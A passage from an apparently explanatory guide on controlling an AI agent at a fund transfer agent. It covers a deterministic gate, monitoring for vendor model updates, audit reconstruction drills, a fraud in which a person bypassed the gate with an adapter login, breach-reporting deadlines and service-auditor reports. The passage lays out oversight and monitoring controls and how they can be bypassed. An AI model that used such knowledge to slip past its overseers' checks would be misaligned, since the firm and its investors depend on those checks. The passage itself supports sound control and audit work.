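A fall in holds needs investigating too, though managers tend to welcome it. Suppose the firm moves its register to a new system, and the migration gives every bank account the same "last changed" date from years ago. Holds for recent bank changes would drop to zero overnight, even though the 30-day rule's code is unchanged and still passes its tests. The firm might miss this if it tracked only the total number of holds.

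Averages can also hide long waits in the queue. If 390 cases have waited ten minutes and ten have waited five days, the average is just over three hours. Reporting the age of the oldest case and the number of cases past their deadline is more useful.

Unexplained changes need an owner and a deadline too. Gong and colleagues record how old each unresolved difference is, when it must go to someone more senior, whether the firm has set money aside for it, and who may write it off. If nobody is named to make that last decision, somebody may clear an old difference just to shorten the list.

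### When the vendor updates the model

A new model doesn't change the gate, so the firm doesn't have to repeat every acceptance test after an update. But the new model may misread different forms than the old one did, send more cases to reviewers or give different confidence scores. If the update also gives the agent a new tool, the firm has to check again what the agent can reach.

Running the new version on 200 old cases will catch a serious deterioration but not a slight one. If the old version misread three amounts and the new one misreads five, the 95% intervals for their error rates are 0.5% to 4.3% and 1.1% to 5.7%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The firm can learn more by running both versions on a week of real documents, without acting on the new version's proposals, and having staff examine the cases where the two disagree. If they disagree on 1% of 10,000 instructions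 a day, staff would have 100 cases a day to examine.

Vendors sometimes update their models without notice. To detect this, the firm can submit the same 20 test documents every morning and compare the extracted fields with the previous day's. The wording of a model's answers normally varies, but if the model suddenly extracts a different account number from the same document, the firm should ask the vendor what changed.

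The firm also needs to be able to reject a new model. The FSB draft describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform the existing non-AI model. In tests, the new model didn't consistently do better, and its training data didn't represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the launch and kept the old model. A transfer agent that rents its AI from a vendor can do the same only if the vendor keeps the old version available. Otherwise, it can have people review more of the new version's work until the results improve, or process the affected tasks by hand.

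### Reconstructing decisions without the vendor

Once a year, the firm should check that it can explain its past decisions with the vendor's login switched off. An auditor picks perhaps 25 cases, including holds, refusals, emergency payments and at least one case more than a year old. Some should come from bank statements or investors' letters instead of the decision log, because the log won't contain cases the firm failed to record.

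Staff who didn't handle the cases then have a day to assemble the full decision record for each one and replay the gate's decision. The drill can use the three results from Guda and colleagues' procedure: a case is complete, incomplete if evidence is missing, or failed if the chain of records is broken or a control rule was violated.

A firm that has never tried to trace a decision through its logs may find that it can't. The first version of Guda and colleagues' system logged the agents' tool calls but didn't link them to the case number, so an auditor who started from a rejected applicant couldn't reliably find which documents and policy checks had led to the rejection. The team then required every tool call to carry the case number, which meant changing every tool's interface. After that, internal audit could reconstruct the full chain of tool calls for any case.

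The UCL prototype also suggests that much depends on the design. Without a separate gate, the direct-agent design filled 38.5% of the required evidence fields and the prompt-policy design filled 53.8%, and the researchers couldn't fully replay any case from either. The design with the gate filled every field in all 48 cases. The researchers chose the fields themselves and built the gate to fill them, so the result doesn't predict how complete a real firm's records would be.

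### When a decision crosses the line

In the third unexplained change in November, somebody used the adapter's login on the 12th to give an investor a new bank account. The entry bypassed the adapter, which normally updates the date of the last change, so the gate still treated the account as long-standing. When a forged request for €42,000 arrived on the 19th, a reviewer approved the payment because the account appeared old and the amount was ordinary.

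To stop the theft, the firm disables the login, asks the bank to recall the money and holds all payments to accounts changed outside the gate. It copies the logs before anyone repairs the systems. The agent can keep answering routine questions if the investigators are satisfied that it wasn't involved. The FSB draft allows for such a partial shutdown, in which a system moves step by step from autonomous to human operation. The firm also repeats the completeness test for earlier months, because the thief may have used the same route before.

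Staff correct the register by restoring the bank details and the investor's 420 units. They enter the correction as a new instruction with two approvals and a reference to the false entry, which stays in the history. An administrator who overwrote the false entry would be making another unauthorised change.

**Compensation.** The units cost €100 each on the 19th and now cost €102, so restoring them costs €42,840, less whatever the bank recovers. The investor should also get any distribution they missed. The fund's other investors shouldn't pay for any of this, so the transfer agent has to reimburse the fund and can then try to recover the money from its insurer or vendor.

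After an incident, the transfer agent tells the fund's manager and the investor. Altering someone's bank details without authority is also a personal data breach. Under the GDPR, the controller has to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If DORA covers the firm, the firm has to send a first notification of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The compliance officer considers whether to report suspected money laundering, and nobody may reveal such a report to the suspect. These deadlines are too short for a firm to start looking for the right form and person after the incident.

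An automated decision can break the rules even if no one loses money. Suppose that in August 2027 a faulty setting lets the AI accept 30 applicants with no person involved. All 30 may be suitable, but the firm has still broken the EU rule on meaningful human intervention. It should have a person review each acceptance, record when the review took place and tell the fund. If the AI also refused applicants without a person involved, the firm should contact them and offer a proper decision by a person.

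Before reopening the route, the firm adds and runs a test that would have caught the fault. The FSB draft also encourages firms to share information about incidents and near misses through secure channels, which helps most when several firms use the same vendor.

### Who does the checking

Gong and colleagues divide the work according to the "three lines" model, which many financial firms already use. For a transfer agent, it might look like this:

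| | Regular work | Must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Handle holds, match changes and payments every day, explain differences | Close a difference that concerns its own entry |
| Risk and compliance | Set the thresholds, check the matching, review overrides and model updates | Approve the instructions it later reviews |
| Internal audit | Choose its own tests, extract its own data, run the reconstruction drill | Design or operate the gate |

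If every instruction goes through the gate, risk staff and auditors can replay all the recorded decisions instead of a sample. As Gong and colleagues point out, replaying them shows only that the gate followed the firm's policy. An auditor also has to consider whether the policy is defensible, for example whether €100,000 is a sensible limit for a fund whose investors mostly hold €20,000.

A small transfer agent may have no audit department, and its one IT specialist may run the gate, the register and the scripts. That person shouldn't also produce the list of changes for the completeness test. The firm can hire an outside auditor for a few days a year, or have the fund's manager do the comparison.

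A fund board can check the boundary without understanding the code. It can ask for the list of routes to the register and the bank, the latest acceptance tests (including the failures), and the explanation for each unmatched change. It can also pick a payment from a bank statement and ask to see its whole decision record by the next day.

### What a controls report covers

Clients of a transfer agent often receive a report from an independent service auditor instead of testing the controls themselves. In the United States this is usually a SOC 1 report, and the international equivalent is an ISAE 3402 report. Both cover controls that matter to the client's financial reporting. A type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a given date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and describes the auditor's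 tests and results.

The transfer agent writes the description of its system and chooses the control objectives, so a client should first check whether they mention the AI agent and the gate. An objective such as "redemptions are authorised and paid to the correct account" would cover much of the boundary. The report probably doesn't cover the legal duty to involve a person in refusing an applicant, because that duty has little to do with financial statements.

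The report may also leave out the AI vendor. Under the "carve-out" method, the auditor doesn't test a subcontractor's controls, and the report lists only the controls that the transfer agent expects the subcontractor to have. The client then needs the vendor's own report. The client is also responsible for some controls, such as telling the transfer agent when someone loses the authority to sign. If the client neglects them, a favourable report on the transfer agent offers little protection.

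Service auditors often test 25 to 60 instances of a frequent manual control. Even if they find no exceptions, a sample of that size rules out only failure rates above roughly 5% to 11%. For an automated control, an auditor may test one instance of each type and rely on the firm's control over software changes for the rest of the year. That is reasonable for the gate, but not for the AI's proposals, which can vary even when the software hasn't changed. Either kind of test may omit a search for changes that bypassed the gate, so the client should ask whether the auditor started from the register or from the log.

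The dates the transfer agent's report covers also matter, because PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's internal control over financial reporting, requires enough evidence to support an opinion as of the company's year-end. If the report ends on 30 September and the client's year ends on 31 December, no tests cover the last three months. Transfer agents commonly bridge such a gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the service auditor hasn't checked that letter, and the vendor may have replaced the model in October.

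Vendors may instead offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Certification requires an outside audit, and the FSB draft treats such certificates as evidence about how a provider governs its AI. But a client can't use one to check whether a transfer agent's payments had the right approvals.
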